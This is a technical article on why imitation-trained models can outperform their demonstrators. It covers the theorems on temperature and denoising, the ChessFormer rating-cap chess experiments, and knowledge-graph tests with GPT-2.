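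Zhang and colleagues prove in their second theorem that greedy play beats the best demonstrator if and only if the network does so at every temperature from zero up to some threshold. As the temperature falls towards zero, the network's probabilities approach those of greedy play, so its expected reward approaches greedy play's. If greedy play is ahead of the best demonstrator by some margin, the network must also be ahead once its expected reward is within that margin of greedy play's. The converse holds because the range includes temperature zero, which is greedy play.

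The theorem reduces a question about temperature to a question about the data: how often is the demonstrators' most common choice a good one?

Zhang and colleagues' variant of the temperature formula exponentiates the probabilities themselves, which flattens them greatly. Unlike the standard formula in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023), it doesn't return the original probabilities at a temperature of 1. The table shows how often the network in the example finds the good move under each formula.

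| Temperature | Standard formula | Formula in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 58% |
| 0.01 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Greedy | 100% | 100% |

The network outperforms the two players at any temperature below 1 under the standard formula, but only below about 0.35 under the paper's formula. For an extreme example of the difference, suppose that a position has 30 legal moves and every demonstrator always plays the same one. At a temperature of 1, a network using the paper's formula would play that move only 9% of the time and would otherwise choose among 29 moves that nobody plays.

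This doesn't affect the theorems, because the first concerns the network's probabilities before temperature is applied, and the second uses only the limit, where the two formulas agree. But temperature values in the theory don't correspond to those in the chess experiment, where a temperature of 1 leaves the original distribution unchanged.

### One erratic player, or several specialists

Zhang and colleagues then give two kinds of data for which greedy play is certain to win. The first needs only one demonstrator. This player chooses a move completely at random with probability $\rho$ and otherwise plays a best move. If there are $|\mathcal{Y}|$ possible moves and one of them is best, the player's probabilities are

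$$f_\rho(\text{best}) = (1-\rho) + \frac{\rho}{|\mathcal{Y}|}, \qquad f_\rho(\text{any other}) = \frac{\rho}{|\mathcal{Y}|}$$

The best move is the most likely one for any $\rho < 1$. With 30 legal moves and $\rho = 0.9$, the player plays the best move 13% of the time and each of the others 3% of the time. A greedy network trained on these games would therefore play perfectly.

So averaging can work within one person by cancelling mistakes that vary from one occasion to the next, but only if those mistakes are scattered. The first player in the worked example makes the same mistake, L, 60% of the time, so a greedy network trained on that player alone would always blunder, as would one trained only on the second player. Greedy play succeeds in that example only because the network learned from both players.

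The other case has $k$ specialists. The possible positions fall into $k$ separate groups, and each specialist plays perfectly in one group and randomly in all the others. For any position, then, one demonstrator knows the answer and $k-1$ are guessing. The mixture gives the best move a probability of

$$\bar f(\text{best}) = \frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k\,|\mathcal{Y}|}$$

and every other move only the second term. With 10 specialists and 20 possible moves, the best move gets 14.5% and each other move 4.5%. Greedy play is again perfect, although nine out of ten voters know nothing about the position. The test has to include positions from at least two groups, because otherwise the specialist in that one group would already score full marks and nobody could do better.

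This works only if specialists guess almost uniformly at random outside their own fields. Suppose the nine who are guessing play the same tempting wrong move with probability $b$ and otherwise choose at random. The wrong move overtakes the best one when $0.9b > 0.1$, that is, when $b$ exceeds about 11%. With $k$ specialists the limit is $1/(k-1)$, so a lone specialist is easier to outvote as $k$ grows. Real players who don't understand a position usually follow rules of thumb that many others have also learned, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

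In both cases, the network finds no move that was unknown to its demonstrators. Under the standard formula, a move that has zero probability for every demonstrator stays at zero at any temperature. The greedy network in the specialist case is better than every specialist overall, but in each position it only equals the one who knows the answer. Cunningham (2023) makes the same distinction in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*. He argues that an imitator can beat the best single person by reducing noise and pooling expertise, but needs something more to beat whoever is best on each question.

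### When the demonstrators share a mistake

With one change to the worked example, both players make blunder L whenever they miss the good move. Each still finds the good move 40% of the time, but the mixture now gives the good move 0.4 and L 0.6. Greedy play always blunders and scores 0, worse than either player. At a temperature of 0.5 the network finds the good move 31% of the time, and at 0.1 only 2%.

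The two players are as skilled as before, but their mistakes now overlap, and even partial overlap can make greedy play fail. If the first player plays L whenever they err, and the second plays L in a fraction $s$ of their errors and R in the rest, the probability of L in the mixture is $0.3 + 0.3s$. Once $s$ exceeds one third, L becomes the most likely move, and the accuracy of greedy play drops from 100% to 0.

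In this version of the example, raising the temperature helps. A temperature of 2 changes the probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 to about 0.45 and 0.55, which weakens the network's mistaken preference enough for it to beat both players. Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as necessary in their setting, but they prove only that the network can't beat every demonstrator with its original probabilities. Raising the temperature is of little use in real chess, where it would also make dozens of other bad moves more likely.

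Zhang and colleagues compare the demonstrators to an audience of 1000-rated players shouting advice to a novice, who always plays the loudest suggestion. The novice will outplay everyone in the audience as long as most of them don't blunder at the same time.

This is close to a much older result about voting. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered a jury choosing between two verdicts, one of them correct. If every juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and the jurors err independently, a majority is more reliable than a single juror, and its reliability approaches certainty as the jury grows. When each juror is right 60% of the time, a majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 jurors and 98% with 101.

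Chess positions offer many options instead of two, and in the worked example no player is right even half the time. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) extends the theorem to such cases. The correct option can win a plurality vote without a majority. If each voter is more likely to choose it than any other single option, it is the most likely winner, and its chance of winning approaches certainty as voters are added. One of the paper's illustrations has the same proportions as the worked example, with 40% for the correct option and 30% for each of two wrong ones.

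Condorcet's theorem needs a large jury, but the worked example gets a perfect result with two players. This is possible because the network has learned how often each player chooses each move, as if the two had voted on the position thousands of times. If they voted only once, they would agree on the good move 16% of the time. In another 48% of votes, one would choose the good move and the other a blunder, and in the remaining 36% they would choose different blunders. With a coin toss to settle ties, the pair would find the good move 16% + 24% = 40% of the time, no better than either player alone.

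For the same reason, independence has a slightly different meaning here and depends only on whether two players' mistakes in a given position fall on the same move. It doesn't matter whether they play badly on the same days, because they never vote together.

A position that misleads one player is likely to mislead others, though, which breaks Condorcet's independence condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives the example of doctors who run separate tests for a virus on the same patient. Something in the patient's physiology could make all the tests unreliable, and then more tests wouldn't help. The article describes a more realistic version of the theorem for two options, in which voters are independent only once the facts of the case are fixed, and some facts mislead everyone. Reliability still rises with group size, but only up to a ceiling, which is the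 probability that the facts lead most people to the right option plus half the probability that they favor neither option.

A chess network's input is the position on the board. Greedy play, which always chooses the move the network rates most likely, is right in positions where the most common human choice is right. More data from similar players won't correct it in the other positions. For example, all the Maias from 1100 to 1400 predict the tempting pawn move b6 in a position where it is a mistake.

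"Diversity" in this theory therefore means only that the demonstrators go wrong in different ways, and they can all have the same rating. A large group may contain few separate opinions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this in a panel of nine language models that sorted 1,000 items into three categories. The study simulated how accurate the panel's majority would be if each model kept its own pattern of errors but voted independently, given the correct answer and the difficulty of the item. The real panel was less accurate than the simulated one, and its nine members were worth only about two independent voters.

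Some positions in a game lead players to make different mistakes, while others lead them to make the same one, so the best temperature may lie between 0 and 1. For example, six players might each find the good move 40% of the time in one third of positions, and otherwise make a blunder that none of the others makes. In the remaining two thirds, each might find it 48% of the time and otherwise make a blunder common to all six.

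| Network's temperature | Good moves |
|---|---|
| 1 (same as each player) | 45% |
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| Greedy | 33% |

Greedy play gets the first group of positions right and all the others wrong, so it loses to every player. At moderate temperatures the network beats them all, because it avoids most of the scattered mistakes but doesn't yet make the shared mistake every time. Zhang and colleagues' second theorem doesn't rule this out, since it covers only temperatures below a certain point. A chess model that failed to beat its demonstrators with greedy play might still beat them at a temperature of 0.5.

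### When those who know more supply more of the data

All the results so far assume that each demonstrator is equally likely to have supplied the move in any given position. Abreu and colleagues drop this assumption, which Zhang and colleagues had already identified as a possible way around their first theorem. Let $g(i \mid x)$ be the share of the data on input $x$ that comes from demonstrator $i$. With two demonstrators, $a$ and $b$, the network's expected reward on that input at a temperature of 1 is

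$$r_x(\bar f) = g(a \mid x)\, r_x(f_a) + g(b \mid x)\, r_x(f_b)$$

To beat $a$ overall, the network has to gain on average from the occasions when it copies $b$ instead. To beat $b$, it has to gain from the occasions when it copies $a$. This gives two inequalities:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[g(b \mid x)\,(r_x(f_b) - r_x(f_a))\big] > 0$$

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[g(a \mid x)\,(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\big] > 0$$

Adding them together produces the condition that Abreu and colleagues state as their theorem:

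$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

The first bracket is $a$'s advantage in skill on input $x$, and the second is $a$'s advantage in data. The product is positive when the demonstrator who is better on an input also supplies more of the data on it. With equal shares the second bracket is zero, so the condition fails, which recovers Zhang and colleagues' first theorem.

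Suppose that one player handles 90% of endings correctly but only 30% of openings, and that the other does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of each, both score 60%. If each player supplies 80% of the data on the phase they know, the network's accuracy in either phase at a temperature of 1 is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78$$

The network beats both players by 18 percentage points without any change in temperature. It does this through skill selection, mostly imitating the player who knows each phase better because that player supplied most of the data on it. With equal shares of data, the network would score 60%, like the players. If each player instead supplied 80% of the data on the phase they know less about, it would score 42%.

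Cunningham had described this mechanism in 2023 as specialization, along with its weakness. A language model trained to predict text answers questions about water like a hydrologist because hydrologists write a lot about water. It also answers questions about astrology like an astrologer. On topics such as conspiracy theories, where the people who write most may be the least accurate, a model trained by imitation should give worse answers than the average person.

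The theorem gives a necessary condition but not a sufficient one, since the sum of two numbers can be positive when one of them is negative. In a modified version of the example, the first player handles 90% of endings and 80% of openings correctly, and the second handles 30% and 85%. The second player is still slightly better at openings and still supplies 80% of the data on them. The condition holds comfortably, at 0.195, but the network scores 81% and the first player scores 85%. The network gains less in openings from the second player's data than it loses in endings. Proving that a network will win requires checking both of the original inequalities.

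Selection doesn't require mistakes to be scattered, and Abreu and colleagues present it as the method that still works when people who don't know a subject share the same misconceptions about it. It can also be combined with greedy play. With the correct answer at 78%, a greedy network would choose it every time. Specialists who supply most of the data on their own subject can't be outvoted, unlike the lone specialist in the previous section.

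A chess archive probably has some selection in it, because people who often play a particular opening supply more of the games that contain it and have presumably learned something about it. If a chess network did slightly better than its best demonstrator at a temperature of 1, that would suggest that in chess, too, players supply more data where they know more. It wouldn't contradict the theory of averaging.

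### From single decisions to chess games

The theorems concern single decisions, but the result of a game depends on many decisions together. Suppose again that one player is good at openings and another at endings, and that each succeeds 90% of the time in their own phase and 10% in the other. If winning requires success in both phases, each player wins $0.9 \times 0.1$, or 9% of games. At a temperature of 1, a network that copies each player half the time in every position succeeds in 50% of openings and 50% of endings, so it wins 25% of its games. It wins more often than either player even though its average reward per decision is the same as theirs, as the first theorem requires.

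This advantage disappears if the data come from real games. The opening specialist plays most of the good openings and so supplies 90% of the data on the endings that follow, but plays those endings badly. The network therefore succeeds in only 18% of them and wins 9% of its games, the same share as its demonstrators. So a proof about average reward isn't enough to predict how a network will score in games, because the score also depends on which players reach which positions.

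Greedy play has a related limitation, because it chooses the most popular move at each step, which may not belong to the most popular plan. Suppose that 51% of players begin with plan A and 49% with plan B. Those who choose A then split 51% to 49% between two continuations, while 99% of those who choose B continue in the same way. The most common two-move sequence belongs to plan B and has a probability of 0.485. Greedy play instead starts plan A and follows its more popular continuation, a sequence with a probability of 0.26. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* points out that lowering the temperature one step at a time doesn't generally lead to the most likely whole sequence.

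With proportions like these, lowering the temperature can even make a model's behaviour less predictable for a while, as *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) shows. The model chooses the first option more often, and that option leads to the more uncertain continuation. In chess, a network might play the most popular first move and reach a position where its demonstrators had no clear preference about what to do next. Whether it loses more games as a result depends on whether the popular move was good, which can't be determined from the probabilities alone.

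The theory also assumes that every position has a positive probability of appearing in the training data, and that every demonstrator has a definite probability of playing each move there. Most middlegame positions are new, so the network can only estimate the average of its demonstrators' probabilities. The theorems apply to the network only insofar as its estimate ranks the same move first as the true average does.

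Finally, every archive is finite. List and Goodin calculated how often the correct option wins outright when voters choose it with a probability of 0.40 and two wrong options with probabilities of 0.35 and 0.25. It wins 41% of the time with 11 votes, 69% with 101 and 97% with 1,001. So when the leading moves are this close in popularity, a network needs about a thousand examples of a position to identify the favourite reliably, unless it generalizes well from other positions. A clearer favourite takes much less data. When the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, 51 votes are enough for the correct option to win 94% of the time.

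Zhang and colleagues simulated five demonstrators to check that the effect holds with limited data. The task was to assign each list of 100 random numbers to one of ten classes according to a fixed linear rule. Each demonstrator used a copy of the rule with its own random errors. A simple linear model then learned from 10,000 examples, each labelled by a randomly chosen demonstrator. It beat the best demonstrator when the demonstrators' versions of the rule differed strongly and the temperature was low. The experimenters generated each demonstrator's errors independently, whereas human chess players learn from the same books and fall for the same traps.

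## The experiment with capped chess ratings

The proofs don't settle whether real chess players' mistakes fall on different moves often enough for a vote to remove them. Zhang and colleagues tested this with ChessFormer, a group of networks that learned only from weaker players on Lichess. ChessFormer is unrelated to Chessformer, the design behind Maia-3. They took the idea from the high ratings of Maia 1100, but they couldn't tell from those ratings how much greedy play contributed. With ChessFormer, they varied both the strength of the demonstrators and the temperature.

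### Networks that play from text alone

Each ChessFormer is a transformer with about 50 million parameters. It reads a game as a string of characters in standard notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predicts the next character from an alphabet of 32. The training text includes each game's moves and result but not the players' ratings. The model is never shown the board or told the rules. To play a legal move, it has to infer from the text where the pieces are, as a person does when playing blindfold.

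Zhang and colleagues started with about a billion games played on Lichess between January and October 2023. They kept only games by players below a rating cap, and trained separate networks with caps of 1000, 1300 and 1500, named ChessFormer 1000, ChessFormer 1300 and ChessFormer 1500. They set no minimum rating, so the 1500 network also learned from beginners. Training each network took 6 to 12 hours on a single Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI.

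Playing above the rating cap is a demanding standard, especially for the 1500 network. Roughly half of all Lichess players are rated below 1500, many of them far below, so a network that plays at exactly 1500 is probably a good deal stronger than its typical demonstrator.

### Measuring strength through Stockfish

ChessFormer's rating comes entirely from games against Stockfish. Stockfish's skill levels have no official Lichess ratings, so Zhang and colleagues estimated them by having levels 1, 3 and 5 play several hundred games on Lichess against three Maia bots, giving Stockfish a tenth of a second per move. The ratings were 1552 ± 45 for level 1, 1842 ± 45 for level 3 and 2142 ± 59 for level 5. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level at each temperature setting. If it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts, it lost the game.

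The Elo formula gives an idea of how much one can learn from those 300 games. The table shows the expected points from 100 games against each level.

| Player's rating | Against level 1 | Against level 3 | Against level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1300 | 19 | 4 | 1 |
| 1450 | 36 | 9 | 2 |
| 1500 | 43 | 12 | 2 |

Nearly all the information comes from level 1, because the other levels beat everybody in this range. A 1000-rated player should score about 5 points from the 300 games and a 1450-rated player about 47, so luck can't plausibly explain the gap. A 1500-rated player should score only about 10 points more than a 1450-rated player, which is less than twice the random variation expected over 300 games. The test can therefore show that a network is far above a cap of 1000, but it can't place a network precisely within the 1400s.

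### Ratings at different temperatures

Zhang and colleagues tested temperatures from 0.001, which is practically greedy play, to 1.5. At 0.001, ChessFormer 1300 reached a rating of about 1500, roughly the same as ChessFormer 1000. It therefore exceeded its cap by about 200 points, while the 1000 network exceeded its cap by 450 to 500. Both networks passed their caps only at low temperatures, and neither did at a temperature of 1.

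ChessFormer 1500 did not pass its cap. Even at its best it played at about the level of its demonstrators.

For the two networks that succeeded, the comparison between temperatures is the strongest part of the experiment, because only the rule for choosing a move changes. The network's parameters, training games and opponents stay the same. Lowering the temperature added nothing to what ChessFormer 1000 had learned about chess, yet the network outperformed its demonstrators only at low temperature. The result agrees with both main theorems.

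### Which moves improve

Lowering the temperature might improve every move slightly or a few moves a great deal. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues recorded 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 played against Stockfish level 1 at a temperature of 0.001. At each of the network's turns, they also drew 100 alternative moves from it at a temperature of 1. They used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move. The network made about 38 moves per game, which gave 382,000 alternatives.

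They call the resulting measure "favor". For a position $x$, it is the average winning chance at the low temperature minus the average at a temperature of 1:

$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim f_{0.001}}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim f_{1}}[r(x,y)]$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the winning chance after move $y$, and $f_{0.001}$ and $f_1$ are the network's move probabilities at the two temperatures. Suppose the network gives 90% probability to a sound move with a 50% winning chance and 10% probability to a blunder with a 10% winning chance. Sampling at temperature 1 then has an average winning chance of 46%, while nearly greedy play at temperature 0.001 has 50%, so the favor is 4 percentage points. If the likely moves are about equally good, the favor is close to zero.

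| Temperature | Average winning chance | Favor (points) | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top 3 | In its top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 0 | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 0.99 | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 2.15 | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

Lowering the temperature raised the winning chance by 2.15 percentage points on average, but it made little difference in most positions and added more than 5 points in some. Zhang and colleagues conclude that low temperature helps mainly through large improvements in a small share of positions. This would be expected if the vote works by removing occasional blunders, since several moves are good enough in an ordinary position.

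The average favor can't easily be converted into rating points. Adding 2.15 percentage points for each of 38 moves gives 82, but a player who starts from an even position can gain at most 50. The sum is too large, probably because Stockfish's estimates assume much better play in the rest of the game than either side will manage. A weak player who avoids a blunder on one move may well waste the advantage a few moves later. Zhang and colleagues base the measure on the performance difference lemma, a theorem about sequences of decisions. The lemma would give the total gain only if $r$ were the chance of winning when the original network, sampling at a temperature of 1, played the rest of the game.

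The accuracy figures also show that the improved play is modest. Even at a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 missed Stockfish's first choice in 70% of positions, and a third of its moves were outside the top five.

One of the paper's examples shows the vote in an endgame. Black has pawns on f2 and h2, each one step from becoming a queen, but Black's own rook on h1 blocks the h-pawn. At a high temperature, the network divides its probability between moving the rook to f1 and moving it to g1. Both moves clear the h-pawn's path, but White's rook can capture Black's rook on f1, where it blocks the f-pawn and guards the h-pawn's promotion square. Black's rook is safe on g1 because the f-pawn protects it. White can then cover both promotion squares by moving a bishop to g2, but Black's rook captures White's rook on a1. As the temperature falls, the probability shifts to g1.

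A beginner can see that the rook has to move out of the way and still choose the wrong square. Zhang and colleagues picked this position to illustrate the effect, so it doesn't show how often the network plays the worse of two moves. The average favor is better evidence because it also counts the positions where that happens.

### Illegal moves

A network that plays chess from text can track a piece's position incorrectly and output a move from a square the piece has left. Low temperatures might therefore raise ChessFormer's rating just by making illegal moves rarer, even if its legal moves were no better. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often ChessFormer attempted illegal moves or how many games it lost that way, but results from a similar network give a rough idea.

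Karvonen (2024) trained text-only networks on Lichess games in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, and Zhang and colleagues built ChessFormer on his code. His 50-million-parameter network played legal moves 99.8% of the time, and 99.9% of moves were legal in a separate test that sampled at a temperature of 1. At rates like these, five illegal attempts in a row should be very rare at a temperature of 1, unless the network's representation of the position is completely wrong.

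The five-attempt rule favours higher temperatures. At 0.001, the network almost always repeats its answer, so if its most likely move is illegal, all five attempts are likely to fail. If 0.2% of its most likely moves are illegal, about 7% of 38-move games would contain one, and the network would immediately lose most of those games. At a temperature of 1, a second attempt would usually produce a legal move. Illegal moves therefore probably slightly reduced the measured benefit of low temperature. Illegal moves may matter more at 1.5, where sampling gives much more weight to unlikely characters.

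This estimate relies on ChessFormer being about as reliable as Karvonen's network. The favor analysis independently supports the same conclusion. At a temperature of 0.001, the network chose Stockfish's preferred move about 30% more often than at a temperature of 1, and an illegal-move rate of a fraction of a percent couldn't explain that difference.

### Do 1500-rated players agree too much?

Zhang and colleagues attribute ChessFormer 1500's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player is not a 2000-rated player who does. Removing random mistakes would then raise a 1000-rated player to 1500 but barely change a 1500-rated player's rating.

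To test this, they measured how much the players in each dataset disagreed about the right move. Their measure is normalized entropy:

$$H(x) = \frac{-\sum_y f(y \mid x)\,\log_2 f(y \mid x)}{\log_2 |\mathcal{Y}|}$$

Here $f(y \mid x)$ is the share of players who chose move $y$ in position $x$, and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of legal moves. The result is 0 if everybody plays the same move and 1 if every legal move is equally popular. In a position with 30 legal moves, a split of 60%, 30% and 10% between three of them gives 0.26, and a split of 90% and 10% between two gives 0.10. Zhang and colleagues sampled a million games from each dataset and averaged the entropy over positions with more than 100 recorded moves. The average was highest with the cap at 1000, lower at 1300 and lowest at 1500, as their explanation predicts.

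This supports the explanation only weakly, because entropy measures how much players disagree, regardless of how good their moves are. If 60% of players find the good move and 40% make the same blunder, greedy play is always right, but reversing the proportions makes it always wrong without changing the entropy. Players also disagree when neither choice is a mistake. For example, some prefer to open with the king's pawn and others with the queen's pawn, and both moves are sound.

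The measure also leaves out most of the middlegame, where many games between weak players are decided, because almost every position there occurs only once and disagreement cannot be measured from a single occurrence. The comparison covers about 3,000 positions per dataset, mostly from openings, early middlegames and endgames, and the positions differ between datasets.

Entropy is also only one of several things that change as the cap rises. Zhang and colleagues argue that ChessFormer 1500 would probably have transcended too if entropy had stayed constant, but they didn't test this by changing the diversity of the data while keeping the players' strength the same. With three caps and one network for each, anything else that rises or falls with the cap would fit the results equally well.

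A more direct measure would be how often the most popular move in a position is a bad one. If players rated around 1500 have mostly stopped leaving pieces undefended, a mistake that varies from player to player, but still share wrong ideas about which exchanges or attacks are good, a vote among them could remove few mistakes. Zhang and colleagues propose something similar. Their common positions and Stockfish's evaluations could be used to check this at each cap, at least outside the middlegame, but they don't report how often the most popular move is bad.

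### Or does a small network stop at 1500?

All three networks finished near 1500, although their rating caps ranged from 1000 to 1500. The same pattern would appear if a 50-million-parameter network playing from text couldn't get much beyond 1500, whatever games it trained on. ChessFormer 1000 would then beat its cap by a wide margin, ChessFormer 1300 by less, and ChessFormer 1500 not at all, even if the three datasets were equally diverse.

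Karvonen's results show that size limits such networks. He trained on 16 million Lichess games without a rating cap, whose players had an average rating of 1690, which he describes as "higher than the model's capability". His 50-million-parameter network scored 64% against Stockfish level 0. He puts that level at about 1300, so the network's rating would be about 1400. A version with half as many layers, trained on the same games for just as long, scored 46%, or about 1270. Doubling the number of layers therefore raised the rating by about 130 points.

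In *Chessformer*, an undated student report, Malmborg and Östlund tried to reproduce Karvonen's work and got a lower rating. Their larger network was about the same size as his and was trained on games by players with an average rating of 1650, but it reached only 1198. It reads whole moves instead of characters, and other details of its training also differ. So a network of this size can fall hundreds of points short of the players it copies, and how it is trained can matter as much as whose games it is trained on.

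Karvonen's 1400 and ChessFormer's 1500 are on different scales, so comparing them doesn't show that weaker demonstrators produced a stronger network. Karvonen derived his figure from Stockfish's own estimate of its lowest level, while Zhang and colleagues calibrated Stockfish on Lichess.

A direct comparison gave the opposite result. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) introduced a chess network that follows written instructions about style, and compared it with many public models, including ChessFormer 1500 and Karvonen's network. Each model played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish limited to a rating of 2000, and the model always played the legal move it considered most likely. ChessFormer 1500 had an estimated rating of 1733, and Karvonen's network 1873. A second estimate, which also used the two networks' games against Badanin's own models, gave 1642 and 1786. Karvonen's network was about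 140 points stronger on both estimates.

(The 1733 doesn't mean that ChessFormer 1500 beats its cap after all. Badanin's scale is calibrated to engines and is not the Lichess scale on which its demonstrators were rated.)

Of two networks of the same size, both playing from text, the one with better demonstrators was therefore stronger. This is evidence against a fixed ceiling at the level of ChessFormer 1500, but it doesn't entirely rule one out, because the networks may also differ in how long they trained. The paper lists 100,000 training steps for ChessFormer, while the file that Badanin tested has 1,030,000 in its name. If that number is a step count, he may have tested a later version than the one Zhang and colleagues rated.

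Allie, the model by Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, also takes a list of moves as input rather than a board position. Without search, it kept pace with people rated up to about 2100, though it has seven times as many parameters as ChessFormer. The lack of a board therefore doesn't by itself explain the limit on ChessFormer's playing strength either.

The most likely explanation is the trade-off suggested by Allie's results, in which voting improves play but imperfect copying weakens it, though nobody has tested this directly. For ChessFormer, the losses seem to start outweighing the gains at a rating of around 1500, and a larger network would presumably reach that point at a higher rating.

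The temperature results could help separate these effects. If a lack of scattered mistakes held ChessFormer 1500 back, lowering the temperature should have raised its rating less than the other two networks' ratings. If poor copying held it back, it should already have been rated well below its demonstrators at a temperature of 1. Zhang and colleagues rated every network at every temperature, but don't make this comparison when they discuss the failure.

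### Ratings that come only from engines

The claim that ChessFormer beat its demonstrators rests on comparing a rating earned against Stockfish with ratings that people earned against one another. Stockfish's own rating was calibrated through games against the Maia bots, whose ratings come largely from playing people. An error in Stockfish's estimated rating would shift all three ChessFormers' ratings by about the same amount. This would hardly affect the result for the 1000 network but could easily move the 1500 network's rating across its cap.

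A larger problem is that a rating earned against one opponent may not predict results against others. At its lower levels, Stockfish mixes very strong moves with deliberate mistakes. Malmborg and Östlund note that these mistakes include blunders no competent human would make. A network could be unusually good or bad at exploiting such an opponent.

Badanin's results show how large this effect can be. In games against Stockfish alone, ChessFormer 1500 rated 76 points above Maia-2. When Badanin estimated the ratings from all 64,746 games in his study, ChessFormer rated 172 points below Maia-2. Changing the set of opponents changed the estimated gap between them by about 250 points. The second estimate is also imperfect, because ChessFormer and Maia-2 never played each other and can be compared only through their games against Stockfish and Badanin's models.

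A chess model's rating can differ greatly depending on whether it plays people or programs. A DeepMind network trained to predict Stockfish's evaluations reached 2895 in blitz games against people on Lichess. The blog post *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search* reports that the network's rating was only 2299 on an account that played over 95% of its games against other bots. ChessFormer might likewise do better against people than its rating suggests.

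ChessFormer 1000's lead of 450 points or more over its cap is larger than the shift in Badanin's study, so it probably reflects a real advantage over its demonstrators. ChessFormer 1300's lead of about 200 points is weaker evidence of such an advantage. As with Maia, part of either lead may also come from never running short of time. These doubts don't affect the comparison between temperatures, because the same network faces the same opponents at each temperature.

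### What later work has repeated

Nobody appears to have trained new networks under the same rating caps and repeated the temperature comparison. Badanin's test is independent, but it covers only greedy play by the released 1500 network, so it can't confirm that the 1000 and 1300 networks exceeded their rating caps. Abreu and colleagues, including several members of the original team, moved from chess to a setting with simulated experts.

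Repeating the experiment would take fairly little computing, since a network trains in less than a day on one processor. Zhang and colleagues' published code has settings for the lowest and highest ratings in the training data and for the size of the network. Training a much larger network on the same games with a cap of 1500 would be particularly useful for finding out what held the small network back. If the small network's own copying errors were the cause, the larger one should pass 1500 at a low temperature. If 1500-rated players mostly share their remaining mistakes, the larger network should copy those mistakes more faithfully and stay near the cap.

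## The same effect with invented facts and language models

Nobody knows how often real chess players make the same mistakes, or exactly how good the best of them is. Abreu and colleagues avoided both problems by inventing the demonstrators and everything they know. Their experiments separate three ways an imitation model can beat its demonstrators. Denoising cancels scattered errors. Skill selection follows the demonstrators who know each kind of question best. Skill generalization combines what different demonstrators know to answer questions that none of them could.

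### An invented world

The facts come from a knowledge graph, a network in which each point is an entity, such as a person or a country, and each link is a fact about how two entities are related. Abreu and colleagues kept the structure of a graph based on Wikidata, a public database of facts, and used a language model to replace the names with fictional ones. The resulting graph has about 25,000 entities, 39 kinds of relation and 54,500 facts, such as that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss. These facts could not have appeared in a language model's earlier training data, so it can learn them only from the simulated demonstrators.

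Each demonstrator gets its own copy of the graph, with errors introduced by a program. The program keeps each true fact with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces one of its two entities with another of the same type, so a false place of death is still a place. To produce training text, the program picks a random entity from a demonstrator's copy and writes a sentence for each fact about it, such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss."

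Abreu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on these paragraphs. They then gave it the beginning of each true sentence and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the missing entity.

A simulated demonstrator that gets a fact wrong makes the same mistake every time it writes about that fact, so any denoising has to come from disagreement between demonstrators.

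### Many demonstrators who know little

In the denoising test, every demonstrator knows the same share of the facts and writes about all the facts equally often. With 100 demonstrators who each knew 20% of the facts, the model's greedy answers were correct more than 80% of the time. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the demonstrators'. This result meets the definition of transcendence more directly than the chess results, because the experimenters set each demonstrator's score.

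For a typical fact, about 20 of the 100 demonstrators write the true answer. It is the most common answer by a wide margin because the other 80 give many different false ones. If every false answer were different, a vote that chose the most common answer and broke ties at random would be right 34% of the time with five demonstrators, 65% with ten and nearly always with 100. GPT-2 has to estimate from its training text how common each answer is, so it can be less accurate than such a vote.

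The experiment shows that denoising works in a language model, as it does in a chess network. It can't show how often real writers make different errors from one another, because the program drew each demonstrator's errors independently.

### Writing about what one knows

Selection depends on demonstrators writing more about what they know. To test it, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each demonstrator a different accuracy in each cluster. Overall, every demonstrator knew only 1% of the facts in one version of the experiment and 10% in the other. If a demonstrator's accuracy in a cluster is $s$, the program writes down a fact from that cluster with probability

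$$p = \alpha s + (1-\alpha)$$

The setting $\alpha$ controls how strongly demonstrators favor what they know. At $\alpha = 0$, they write about everything equally often. At $\alpha = 0.9$, a demonstrator who knows a cluster perfectly always writes about it, and one who knows nothing about it does so 10% of the time.

Abreu and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.8 to 1. Accuracy rose with $\alpha$ and came close to 100% when there were enough demonstrators. This fits their selection theorem.

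Selection faces a harder task when errors are shared. Suppose that a share $c$ of the demonstrators know a fact, while all the others know nothing about its cluster and believe the same false version. Greedy answers are then right only if

$$c > (1-c)(1-\alpha)$$

If 10% of demonstrators know the fact, $\alpha$ has to exceed about 0.89, and if only 1% know it, $\alpha$ has to exceed about 0.99. So selection can overcome a shared misconception only if the people who hold it rarely write about the subject.

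Abreu and colleagues present selection as the remedy for shared misconceptions, but their experiment was probably an easier case. They describe drawing false facts at random, as in the denoising test, and mention no step that gives several demonstrators the same false fact. Greedy answers were also the default. Denoising may therefore have produced part of the improvement, and the clearest evidence for selection is that accuracy rose with $\alpha$.

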